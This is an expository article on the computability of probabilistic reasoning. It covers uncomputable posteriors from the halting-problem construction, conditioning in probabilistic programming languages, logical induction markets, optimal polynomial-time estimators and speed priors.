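The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. In a simplified version with a single program, A, a sampler first flips a fair coin. On tails, it prints fair random binary digits forever, which together form a number x between 0 and 1. On heads, it does the same but also runs A, one step per digit, and if A halts at step h, the sampler makes digit h a 0 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

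Each digit takes finite time to print, so the joint distribution of the coin and x is computable. If A never halts, x carries no information about the coin, and the posterior probability of heads is 1/2. If A halts, the posterior is (4/3) / (4/3 + 1) = 4/7 when digit h is 0, and (2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 2/5 when it is 1.

For any single A, some program has the right answer built in. Ackerman and colleagues therefore put all programs into one distribution:

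1. Number the programs 0, 1, 2, ... and choose program n with probability (4/5) × 5^-n. Program 0 has probability 0.8, program 1 has 0.16, and so on.
2. Run the chosen program and print one fair random binary digit of x per step.
3. If the program halts at step h, make digit h a 0 with probability 2/3, then return to fair digits.

The evidence is x, and the hidden quantity is the number of the chosen program. By Bayes' rule,

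P(n | x) = (4/5) × 5^-n × f_n(x) / T(x)

Here f_n(x) is 1 if program n never halts. If it halts, f_n(x) is 4/3 when the digit at the halting step is 0 and 2/3 when that digit is 1. T(x) is the sum of the numerators over all programs. Multiplying it by 15/4 gives

(15/4) × T(x) = 3f_0(x) + 3f_1(x)/5 + 3f_2(x)/25 + ...

Each 3f_n(x) is 2, 3 or 4, so these are the digits of a number in base 5. The digit for program n is 3 if the program runs forever, and 2 or 4 if it halts. For instance, if the number begins 4.32, programs 0 and 2 halt and program 1 runs forever.

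Anyone who could compute the posterior probability of program 0 could divide 0.8 × f_0(x) by it to obtain T(x). The only other information they would need is whether and when program 0 halts, a single fact that can be built into a program. They could then read off the base-5 digits of T(x). T(x) lies between 2.5 and 3 if its first digit is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if it is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if it is 4, so an approximation to within 0.2 determines the first digit. Each further digit requires five times the precision. This would solve the halting problem, so no program can compute the posterior.

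### Why more digits don't help

Suppose program 1 is still running after a trillion steps and, for simplicity, that no other program ever halts. Given the first trillion digits of x, the posterior probability of program 0 is 0.8. If program 1 never halts, the posterior given all of x is also 0.8. If it halts later, that posterior is about 0.76 or 0.85, depending on a later digit of x. Reading another trillion digits and running program 1 for another trillion steps may bring us no closer to knowing which of the three values is correct.

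The posterior given the first m digits is always computable. An algorithm can run each program with non-negligible prior probability for m steps and treat those still running as if they never halt. As m grows, these posteriors converge to the exact one, which is therefore limit-computable. But no program can compute how many digits a given accuracy requires.

*On computability and disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) shows that conditioning gets no harder than this when the posterior is continuous. It is then exactly as hard as finding the limit of an arbitrary convergent sequence with no known error bound. A method for either problem would yield a method for the other.

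### Ignoring evidence of probability zero

The proof has to work for a random x, because the definition allows the posterior to take any value on a set of probability zero. A proof that relied on one particular x, such as 1/3, would not be enough. Neither would one that covered every number whose digits a program can print, because together those numbers have probability zero.

Suppose a program could compute the posterior for every x outside some set of probability zero. To find out whether program n halts, a second program could run this one on all sequences of coin flips of increasing length, using the flips as digits of x, and record what each result implies about program n. Every x outside the exceptional set gives the correct answer, so the sequences that give it eventually have a total probability of more than 1/2. The wrong answer can never reach that total. The second program could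 therefore wait until one answer passes 1/2 and print it, which would again solve the halting problem.

Ackerman and colleagues also prove that a program would solve the halting problem even if it approximated the posterior only from below, or only from above, and worked only for evidence values with total probability above 5/6. They also build a smoothed version of the example in which the posterior is continuous everywhere but still uncomputable, so jumps do not explain the result.

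Bauwens (2015), in *Conditional measure and the violation of Van Lambalgen's theorem for Martin-Löf randomness*, gives another simple example and a consequence for the theory of random sequences. Sequences are random here if they pass every test of a certain computable kind. By Van Lambalgen's theorem, two sequences of fair coin flips are jointly random exactly when one is random and the other is random even to someone who knows the first. Bauwens constructs a computable joint distribution for which the analogous statement fails. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) shows that one direction still holds when the posterior is computable from the first sequence. In that case, if the pair is random, the second sequence is random given the first.

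### Three cases in which conditioning works

Ackerman and colleagues also explain why the halting problem doesn't prevent statisticians from conditioning on data every day. If the evidence can only take separate values such as 0, 1, 2, ..., each with positive probability, a program can identify the value after reading a finite amount of input. It can then compute the posterior as a ratio of two probabilities. Rejection sampling also works, because with probability 1 a sample matches the evidence after finitely many tries.

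A program can condition on a continuous quantity if it has a formula for the quantity's *density*, the probability per unit of length near a given value. Suppose the density p(x | y) of the evidence x given the hidden value y is computable and never exceeds some bound B. A program can then compute the posterior probability that y lies in a set by averaging p(x | y) over the prior, counting it as zero when y is outside the set, and dividing by the average over all y. It can also sample the posterior by drawing y from the prior and keeping it with probability p(x | y) / B. In the halting construction, the density of x given program n is f_n(x). Each f_n is computable, but no single program can compute them all, because it would have to decide which programs halt.

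Independent noise provides the missing formula. Suppose an instrument reports x = u + e, where u is the true value and e is an error, independent of the rest of the model, with a bounded, computable density. The density of x given u is then the error density at x − u, however complicated the process that produced u. The program only has to sample that process and average the results.

An example from the 2015 paper, simplified here to a single program A, uses wave-shaped densities to show how much difference noise makes. Flip a fair coin and let k be the step at which A halts. On heads, u has density 1 + cos(2^(k+1) πu) between 0 and 1. On tails, it has density 1 − cos(2^(k+1) πu). If A never halts, u is uniform either way. A sampler can print the first k binary digits of u before A halts, because the waves are narrow enough to average out over every interval those digits describe.

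The table gives the posterior probability of heads when the reading is 0.5, first with no noise and then with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.01.

| A halts at step | Exact reading | Noisy reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2, to within 10^-14 |
| Never | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without noise, a program can tell 1 from 1/2 only by finding out whether A ever halts. Noise means it needs to run A for only seven steps, because any later halt produces waves too fine for the instrument to detect.

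The noisy posterior converges to the exact one as the standard deviation of the noise goes to zero, but this does not make the exact posterior computable. The noise has to be small compared with the width of the waves, and no program can work out from A how small that is.

### Are real measurements ever exact?

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI*, Roy leans toward the view that the theorem has no practical importance because real instruments are noisy. In a noisy world, he says, it seems that "many theoretical obstructions melt away". He also cites work by Braverman, Grigo and Rojas on systems that evolve over time, whose long-run statistics can be uncomputable but become computable when a little noise is added.

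An instrument that stores 50 binary digits reports an interval, not an exact real number. If that interval has positive probability, the posterior given the stored digits is computable even without noise. Computing a posterior from a finite set of rounded readings therefore never requires solving the halting problem.

However, the noise has to be part of the model, be independent of everything else, and have a density the program can compute. Adding noise only to make the calculation possible changes the inference problem. A computable posterior can also take far too long to compute. Rejection sampling is already slow with 50 bits of evidence, and very precise instruments produce more than that.

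### General-purpose probabilistic programming

The theorem matters most for *probabilistic programming languages*, in which a user writes a program that draws random values and states what has been observed, and the system does the conditioning. Ackerman and colleagues note that the most expressive of these languages can describe every computable distribution. So no language that expressive can offer a conditioning command that works for every model users can write and every real-valued observation.

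The 2010 paper also covers conditioning programs that are required only to print true statements about posteriors. For any such program and any computable joint distribution on two numbers between 0 and 1, Ackerman and colleagues show how to write another description of the same distribution from which the program prints nothing informative about the posterior at a chosen computable x. The description includes a copy of the conditioning program and runs it on the description itself. It specifies the original distribution unless the copy prints an informative statement about that posterior. In that case, it would switch to a very similar distribution that places a tiny probability on exactly x, chosen to make the statement false. Because the program prints only true statements, it can never print one that triggers the switch. A useful system therefore has to rely on how users write their models,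 as well as on the distributions those models specify.

Existing probabilistic programming languages such as Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC mostly weight possible hidden values by the density of the observed data, as Saad (2026) describes in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*. This can fail when users observe an exact function of a random value. In Saad's example, X has a standard normal distribution and the observation is X² = 4, so X must be 2 or −2 with equal probability. Random draws essentially never hit either value, and some systems silently give every draw a weight of zero. Others make the user add artificial noise, which changes the model. Saad derives a version of Bayes' rule that handles this case and many others, but it assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. The rule determines the correct posterior but does not guarantee that an ordinary computer can calculate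 it.

Di Gianantonio and Edalat (2025), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming*, restrict the evidence instead. They represent an event by two non-overlapping regions, one where a finite reading can confirm the event and one where it can rule the event out. The event "x is between 0.3 and 0.4" fits this scheme well, whereas "x is exactly 0.3" does not, because a finite reading can refute it but never confirm it. Conditioning on events that fit the scheme is computable, and the framework uses densities for exact observations.

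Another approach is to use symmetry. If the order of the data doesn't matter, they behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution, by de Finetti's theorem. Cameron Freer and Roy showed how to turn any program that samples such a sequence into one that computes the posterior over the unknown distribution, even in many models without densities. *Probabilistic programming interfaces for random graphs* (2023) points out that building this symmetry into a language also speeds up inference, because it makes clear which quantities are independent.

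The method does not carry over fully to networks. If the labels on a network's nodes don't matter, the network can be described by giving each node a hidden random number and making the links independent once those numbers are fixed. *On the computability of graphons* (2018) reports that a program may be able to sample the network even though no such description is computable. In some special cases, a program can find such a description that reproduces the network's distribution with an arbitrarily small error, but not zero error.

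## Logical induction and probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

Whether a given program ever halts is a mathematical question, and ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. One of its laws is that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this law to the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the statement is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms must give it probability 1. If it is false, they must give it probability 0. Most people asked to bet would give it probability 1/10, which breaks the law in either case.

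*Logical omniscience* is the requirement that a rational agent give probability 1 to every theorem. Meeting it is computationally hard even for the 300 coins. If every outcome has positive probability, a formula has probability 0 exactly when it has no solution, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability has to solve 3-SAT. In arithmetic, no computer can meet the requirement.

### Why no program can be logically omniscient

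Suppose that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. A sentence is *refutable* if its negation is a theorem. Suppose also that a program Q can compute a probability for every sentence to any requested precision, giving 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. Sentences that are neither may get any probability.

For any program p, let S(p) be the sentence "p, given its own text as input, prints 1 and halts". Peano arithmetic can verify any finished computation step by step. So it proves S(p) if p prints 1 on that input and halts, and refutes S(p) if p prints 0 and halts.

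Given Q, we can write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses Q to compute the probability of S(p) to within 0.1. D prints 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. When D runs on its own text, it must therefore print 0 or 1. If it prints 1, S(D) is a theorem and has probability 1, so the result was at least 0.9 and D should have printed 0. If it prints 0, S(D) is refutable and has probability 0, so D should have printed 1. Both cases are contradictory, so Q cannot exist.

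The theorems and the refutable sentences are therefore *computably inseparable*. No program can sort all sentences into two groups with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, even if the remaining sentences can go in either. The same proof rules out computable probability assignments that meet much weaker conditions, such as giving every theorem a probability above 2/3 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/3.

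A limit-computable assignment can easily converge to 1 on every provable sentence and 0 on every refutable one. A program can start every sentence at 1/2, search through all possible proofs, and change the probability to 1 or 0 when it finds a proof or a refutation. But until then the probability is uninformative, and that is when someone would want it. The program also gives 1/2 forever to every sentence that the axioms leave undecided. This breaks the laws of probability, because such a sentence can split into two mutually exclusive cases that are also undecided. Each case gets 1/2, so the sentence should get 1.

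### Hacking's weaker demand

The philosophical discussion goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967 Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of pi could comply with the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking took up this problem the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* and proposed tying the laws of probability to what a person knows. In his version, people have to give a sentence probability 1 only when they know it is a logical truth.

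Hacking supported this by reexamining the usual argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can't make a Dutch book against someone who gives a theorem probability 0.9 without knowing that it is a theorem, so a bookmaker who knows no more logic than the customer can't be sure of winning.

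Hacking's proposal permits too much. If a formula has come out true in the first 1,023 rows of a 1,024-row truth table, most people would be fairly confident that it is true in every row, but Hacking's rule allows any probability until the last row is checked. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) treats "this theory implies that observation" as a basic statement with its own probability. Discovering the implication can then support the theory, as when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Garber's approach allows for logical learning, but it doesn't determine how probable the implication should be before anyone has derived it.

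### Sentences priced as shares

Logical induction keeps Hacking's idea that the bookmaker should have no unfair advantage, but measures that advantage in computing time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explicitly present logical induction as a replacement for logical omniscience in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

Logical induction uses a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A *deductive process* adds theorems to a public list, which on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

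A *trader* is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy can depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Unsettled shares also need a value. An assignment of true and false to all sentences is *plausible* on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list true. Each plausible assignment gives a value for a trader's holdings. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all plausible assignments, are bounded below but not above. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. An agent whose prices meet the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

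For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader risks at most $4.50 before then and is $50 ahead by day 100. Its profit grows without limit, so this market fails the criterion.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list of proved sentences, the shares are worth at least $10 under every plausible assignment of truth values. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays only when a proof appears. In such a market, an undecidable sentence and its negation would both be worthless, whereas a logical inductor's prices for them approach a total of $1.

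### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program and prove that it meets the criterion. It first lists all polynomial-time traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial and stopping the program if it exceeds the polynomial's time limit. It then pairs each trader with every whole-dollar budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget. Finally, it combines all the traders into a single firm. Trader k with a budget of b dollars joins on day k, with its trades multiplied by 2^-(k+b). The firm can never lose more than $2.

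The remaining step is to find prices at which the firm can't make money. An adjustment rule takes any list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Strategies are continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys shares in a sentence only if they already cost $1 and sells them only if they cost nothing, so it can't profit whichever sentences turn out to be true.

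Suppose only two traders trade shares in a sentence. At price p, the first buys 2 × (0.9 − p) shares and the second buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means a sale. Their orders add up to 2.1 − 3p, which is zero when p is 0.7. At 70 cents, the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4. The price is a weighted average of the two traders' opinions, 0.9 and 0.3, with the first counted twice. If the sentence turns out to be true, the second trader loses 12 cents to the first. A trader that keeps losing runs out of money and stops affecting prices.

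Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance its orders. A continuous trader's order must be zero at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, so a balancing price exists.

The program can't always compute the exact fixed point, so it searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^-n dollars on day n. The firm's total gain is then less than $1. Since the rest of the firm can lose at most $2, trader k with a budget of b dollars can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Because this limit is fixed for each trader, none can exploit the market. But with a $5 budget, the limit is about $98,000 for trader 10 and about 10^32 dollars for trader 100. The market may therefore take a very long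 time to correct pricing errors that only traders far down the list can detect.

### What the criterion guarantees

The proofs of most of the guarantees describe a trader that would exploit any market without the guaranteed property. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices satisfy all the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at zero. The inseparability proof shows that no program can compute these limits, but they are limit-computable because the daily prices are computable.

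The probabilities of undecidable sentences end up strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total but could collect any number of shares that might still be worth $1 each. By a related argument, logical inductors dominate the universal semimeasure behind Solomonoff's prior in the limit.

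The most important guarantee concerns patterns that traders can recognize before the deductive process confirms them. Suppose a very slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it by running the program might take 10^n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy shares for less than 95 cents and wait for the proofs, making at least 5 cents each time. The sum of the prices of "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" also approaches $1, even while nobody can tell which is correct.

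Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. In a quickly generated sequence of sentences that the axioms decide, if infinitely many are priced near 80 cents and the fraction of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The fraction may never converge, as in an example from Garrabrant and colleagues where sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of pi decides whether a whole block is true. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence considered alone, but at the end of a block most of the sentences so far have the same truth value.

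The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. If B is consistent with the axioms, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom.

### A remote digit of pi

Savage's question about the remote digit now has a precise answer. Let sentence n be the claim that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than the universe has atoms. The example would be different for the nth digit of pi, because a trader has time to compute that digit on day n, so a logical inductor learns to price statements about nth digits near $0 or $1.

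Suppose one in ten of the Ackermann digits is a 7, and no efficient trader can pick out an infinite subset with a different proportion, even using the market's prices. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy a share each time. A thousand shares would cost $80 and pay about $100. The trader has to limit how many unsettled shares it holds, so it may wait a very long time between purchases, but its profit still grows without bound. If the price kept rising to 12 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 10 cents. Each sentence's price later moves to $0 or $1, when the deductive process settles the sentence.

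The result depends on the supposition about pi, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove. It also gives no date by which the price has to be close to 10 cents.

### Running time and objections

The algorithm is computable because each day's work is finite, but Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on its running time, which depends on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices. The search for prices alone makes the algorithm impractical. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^20 possible price lists, and the program has to test each list against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. The search also grows over time, because the program has to cover more sentences and use finer prices as the firm's permitted gain halves every day.

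A second problem is that no program can calculate how long the prices take to become accurate, and a faster search would not change this. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever outside the margin after the calculated day. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and the check would eventually rule out any other sentence, because its limiting price is below $1. But no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem.

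The criterion also places no constraint on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on day 23. They describe their result as a theoretical ideal, comparable to Solomonoff's prior rather than to practical inference methods. They also suggest a practical version for a narrow domain, with simple, fast traders and approximate prices, but leave open whether it would work.

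Another objection is that logical inductors fail a test Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, which requires an agent who has seen every instance of a universal statement to become certain of the statement. Peano arithmetic can prove, for each n, that no proof of n characters leads from its axioms to a contradiction, but by Gödel's theorem it can't prove the general statement that none ever will. The price of the general statement therefore stays below $1 even in the limit. No computable procedure can have limiting probabilities that obey the laws of probability and also pass Gaifman's test. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) covers limitative results for computable inductive logics.

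Logical induction only partly answers Savage's complaint about the effort of thinking. A logical inductor assigns a sensible probability to the digit before anyone computes it, but it cannot decide whether computing the digit is worth the effort, or concentrate on one question that matters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty, for programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If a program cooperates only when it can prove that the other will cooperate, it has no basis for a decision when its search for a proof runs out of time, whereas a logical inductor would at least give it a probability that the other will cooperate.

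### The best guess in polynomial time

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), which presents a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, starts from single questions with definite answers. In one example, a car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten-to-one odds that the number isn't prime. About 6% of numbers that size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or 22%. A $1 bet that wins $10 with probability 0.22 has an expected profit of $1.42, so it is worth taking, even though it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

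Kosoy asks what makes 22% a good answer when the true answer is no. The definition requires a set of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the questions one might face. An *estimator* is a program that answers with a number in time polynomial in k. Its error is the average of the squared difference between its answer and the truth, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. In the basic version, an estimator P is *optimal* if, for every polynomial-time estimator R,

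error of P ≤ error of R + ε(k)

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k.

A reasoner minimizes its expected squared error by reporting the probability it actually believes. If 22% of some indistinguishable questions have the answer yes, always answering 0.22 gives an average error of about 0.17, compared with 0.22 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 1/2. A faster reasoner may do better by distinguishing the questions. Computers can test for primes in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator for the license plates would get essentially every answer right, and 22% is the best guess only for someone limited to mental arithmetic.

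If one-way functions exist, a polynomial-time agent can do no better on some questions than to always answer 1/2. In such a question, the agent is given the output of a one-way function and asked for the probability that a certain bit of information about the input is 1. No efficient program can guess this bit better than chance, even though the output may determine it completely.

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are calibrated, given some conditions on how often an answer comes up. Adding the estimates for mutually exclusive answers gives an optimal estimate that one of them is correct. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate for A given B, provided B is not too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average.

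One objection is that the probability depends on the chosen distribution of questions. When estimating whether a seven-digit license plate number is prime, we could treat it as a random seven-digit number or as a random one not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the two groups have different proportions of primes. Kosoy's partial answer is that an optimal estimator for the whole set of questions is also close to optimal on any subset that a program can quickly recognize and that isn't too rare. An optimal estimator therefore can't ignore divisibility by 3. But the theory gives no guarantee for a single question, and an optimal estimator may even assign probability 0 to a question whose answer is yes, as long as this happens rarely enough.

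### When optimal estimators exist

Kosoy proves two existence theorems, both for a weaker standard in which ε needs to be small only on average over different time limits. In the first, the estimator receives an advice string for each problem size and time limit, and the string's length grows logarithmically. The advice is the best program of that length. More time may always allow a better program, but the error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so if one repeatedly squares the time limit, the error can drop by 0.01 or more at most 100 times. The theorem covers every set of questions, including uncomputable ones, for which the advice may be impossible to find.

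The second theorem holds without advice if an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. For example, a program can pick two large random primes and multiply them, and the question can be whether the smaller prime ends in 7. The program can check this directly from the primes, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it. The product's last digit doesn't help, since a quarter of the smaller primes end in 7 whatever that digit is. If the rest of the product doesn't help any efficient program either, the optimal estimate is a probability of 1/4.

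The estimator in this theorem generates practice questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the program with the smallest squared error to answer the real question. It runs in polynomial time because the permitted length grows only logarithmically. With programs of up to 20 bits, it tests about two million programs on 160,000 practice questions each, which takes more than 300 billion runs. Few useful programs fit into 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of programs to test, so this method is also far from practical.

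Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose that for size k the only question is whether the kth program ever halts. An estimator that always answers 0 has no error when the program runs forever, and one that always answers 1 has no error when it halts. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both at every size, so its answers must be almost exactly right for all large k, and it would therefore solve the halting problem.

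Kosoy doubts that sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" have meaningful probabilities, because no fixed amount of time is sure to settle a bet on them. Logical inductors assign probabilities to these sentences too, by valuing unsettled shares in every plausible way, but they have no computable deadline for becoming accurate. Optimal estimators have a definite time limit for each question, but they need a distribution over questions, and their guarantee holds only on average over it.

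## Speed priors, which charge hypotheses for running time

A *speed prior* gives a program less weight the longer it takes to produce the data. It penalizes slow hypotheses, whereas optimal estimators put a time limit on the reasoner. Solomonoff's prior M does not depend on running time, so a 100-bit program that finishes in a second gets the same weight as one that needs longer than the age of the universe.

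The price comes from a measure that Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. If a program p takes t steps to print a string x, its cost is

|p| + log2 t

The *Levin complexity* of x, written Kt(x), is the lowest cost of any program that prints x. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps, or about a trillion, costs 100 + 40 = 140. That is as much as a 140-bit program that runs at once. (No program quite runs at once, because the machine needs a step to read each bit. An exact match would be a program of about 133 bits that finishes as soon as the machine has read it.)

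The logarithm reflects how long search takes. Running every 100-bit program for 2^40 steps takes 2^140 steps in total, the same as running every 140-bit program for one step. So Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the time it takes to find a program for x by trial and error.

### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, turned this kind of search into a prior, which also appeared as a separate paper in 2002. The search, called FAST, runs in phases. In phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so phase 140 gives each 100-bit program 2^40 steps and each 139-bit program two. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. Schmidhuber's postulate is that data which take longer than t to compute in this way should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. Each phase therefore gets half the weight of the previous one:

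S_Fast(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^-i × (the sum of 2^-|p| over the programs p that print something starting with x in phase i)

The postulate assumes that whatever computes our universe has limited resources. In the lecture *Speed Prior*, published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber compares this to the files on a computer, most of which took microseconds to compute and very few of which took days.

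S_Fast is easy to sample from. The sampler flips a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i flips, it sets an allowance of 2^i steps. It then runs a program made of random bits, halving the allowance whenever the machine reads another bit. Every run ends, but the average running time is infinite, because each extra flip is half as likely and doubles the allowance.

This procedure charges a program for its length twice. The random bits match the program with probability 2^-|p|, and reading them shrinks the time allowance by the same factor. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that S_Fast(x) equals the sum of 2^-2|p| / t, up to a constant factor. They propose a variant that charges for length only once:

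S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| / t over the programs p that print something starting with x, where t is the time p takes to do so

The 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps has weight 2^-140 in S_Kt. In S_Fast its weight is about 2^-240, the same as for a 120-bit program that finishes almost immediately.

Both priors are semimeasures, and both increasingly favor faster programs as the sequence gets longer. If one program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n steps and another takes n² steps, the weight of the first relative to the second grows in proportion to n, whereas under M the ratio stays constant.

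### What speed priors learn to predict

For any computable sequence, the probability M gives to the first n bits stays above a positive constant as n grows. Speed priors have no such lower bound, because printing n bits takes at least n steps. S_Kt therefore gives the first n bits of any sequence a probability of at most 1/n.

But the probability of a quickly computable sequence falls slowly enough for learning. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps. S_Kt gives those bits a probability of at least 2^-100 / n². As with M, each lost bet on the likelier bit at least halves the probability, so there can be at most 139 losses in the first million bets and at most 179 in the first trillion. Under M there can be at most 100 losses, however many bets are made.

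Filan and colleagues prove that, for both S_Fast and S_Kt, the number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time.

For S_Kt they also cover random sources, provided that a polynomial-time program can calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. Let L be the expected number of errors in n predictions by someone who knows the source. The expected number of additional errors from using S_Kt is at most

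2D + 2√(L × D)

where D grows at most in proportion to log n. For example, take a million flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so that L is 100,000, and suppose D is 100. The limit is then about 6,500 additional errors, or 0.65% of the predictions. This percentage shrinks toward zero as n grows. The theorem also covers other measures of loss, as long as each prediction costs between 0 and 1.

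The proof doesn't work for S_Fast with random sources. A program that reproduces a million fair coin flips has to contain about a million bits. S_Kt halves a program's weight once for each bit, which matches the probability of 2^-1,000,000 that the source gives the flips. S_Fast halves the weight twice for each bit, so its guaranteed probability falls by another factor of two relative to the source's with every flip. If S_Fast were really as low as the guarantee allows, it would in effect square the source's probabilities, and after normalizing it would give the 90% coin about a 99% chance of heads. Filan and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for S_Fast, but left the question open.

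### Why a prior that favors fast programs is slow

Speed priors are computable, unlike M, because a program can stop searching once the remaining candidates have too little weight to matter. Filan and colleagues give these upper limits on the time needed to approximate each prior to any fixed percentage:

| String | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any n bits | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
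| Next to the start of a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial in n | Exponential in a power of n |

The second row concerns the two possible continuations of the first n bits, which is what a predictor has to compare.

To approximate S_Fast(x) for an n-bit string x, a program runs k phases of FAST and adds up the weights it finds. All later phases together contribute at most 2^-k. Because some program copies x, S_Fast(x) is never much below 2^-2n, so slightly more than 2n phases are enough. For a 20-bit string, ignoring smaller terms, this takes about 40 phases and 10^14 steps.

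S_Kt needs far more phases because it penalizes long programs less. After k phases, FAST hasn't tried any program longer than k bits. In the worst case, these untried programs finish as soon as the machine has read them, and together they contribute up to 1/(k + 1). For an n-bit string x, S_Kt(x) may be as low as about 2^-n, so reducing the untried programs' contribution below S_Kt(x) can take about 2^n phases, each twice as long as the last. A 20-bit string can take about a million phases, or some 2^1,000,000 steps.

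Better algorithms may exist, but none can run in polynomial time. The proof is Putnam's diagonal argument with "polynomial-time" in place of "computable". If a polynomial-time program could calculate S_Kt to within 1%, a predictor could use it, and the sequence that makes every prediction wrong would take only polynomial time to print. On such a sequence, the predictor's errors in the first n bits should be at most proportional to log n, but it gets every bit wrong. The same argument works for S_Fast, and it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

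The time penalty favors fast hypotheses, but the prior is still slow to compute. A predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence must take more than polynomial time. It also has to find the right program among exponentially many others, and a program's speed doesn't make it easier to recognize. The table lists the running time for S_Fast as polynomial in n, which leaves out a constant factor from this search. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence, that factor is 2^200, or about 10^60.

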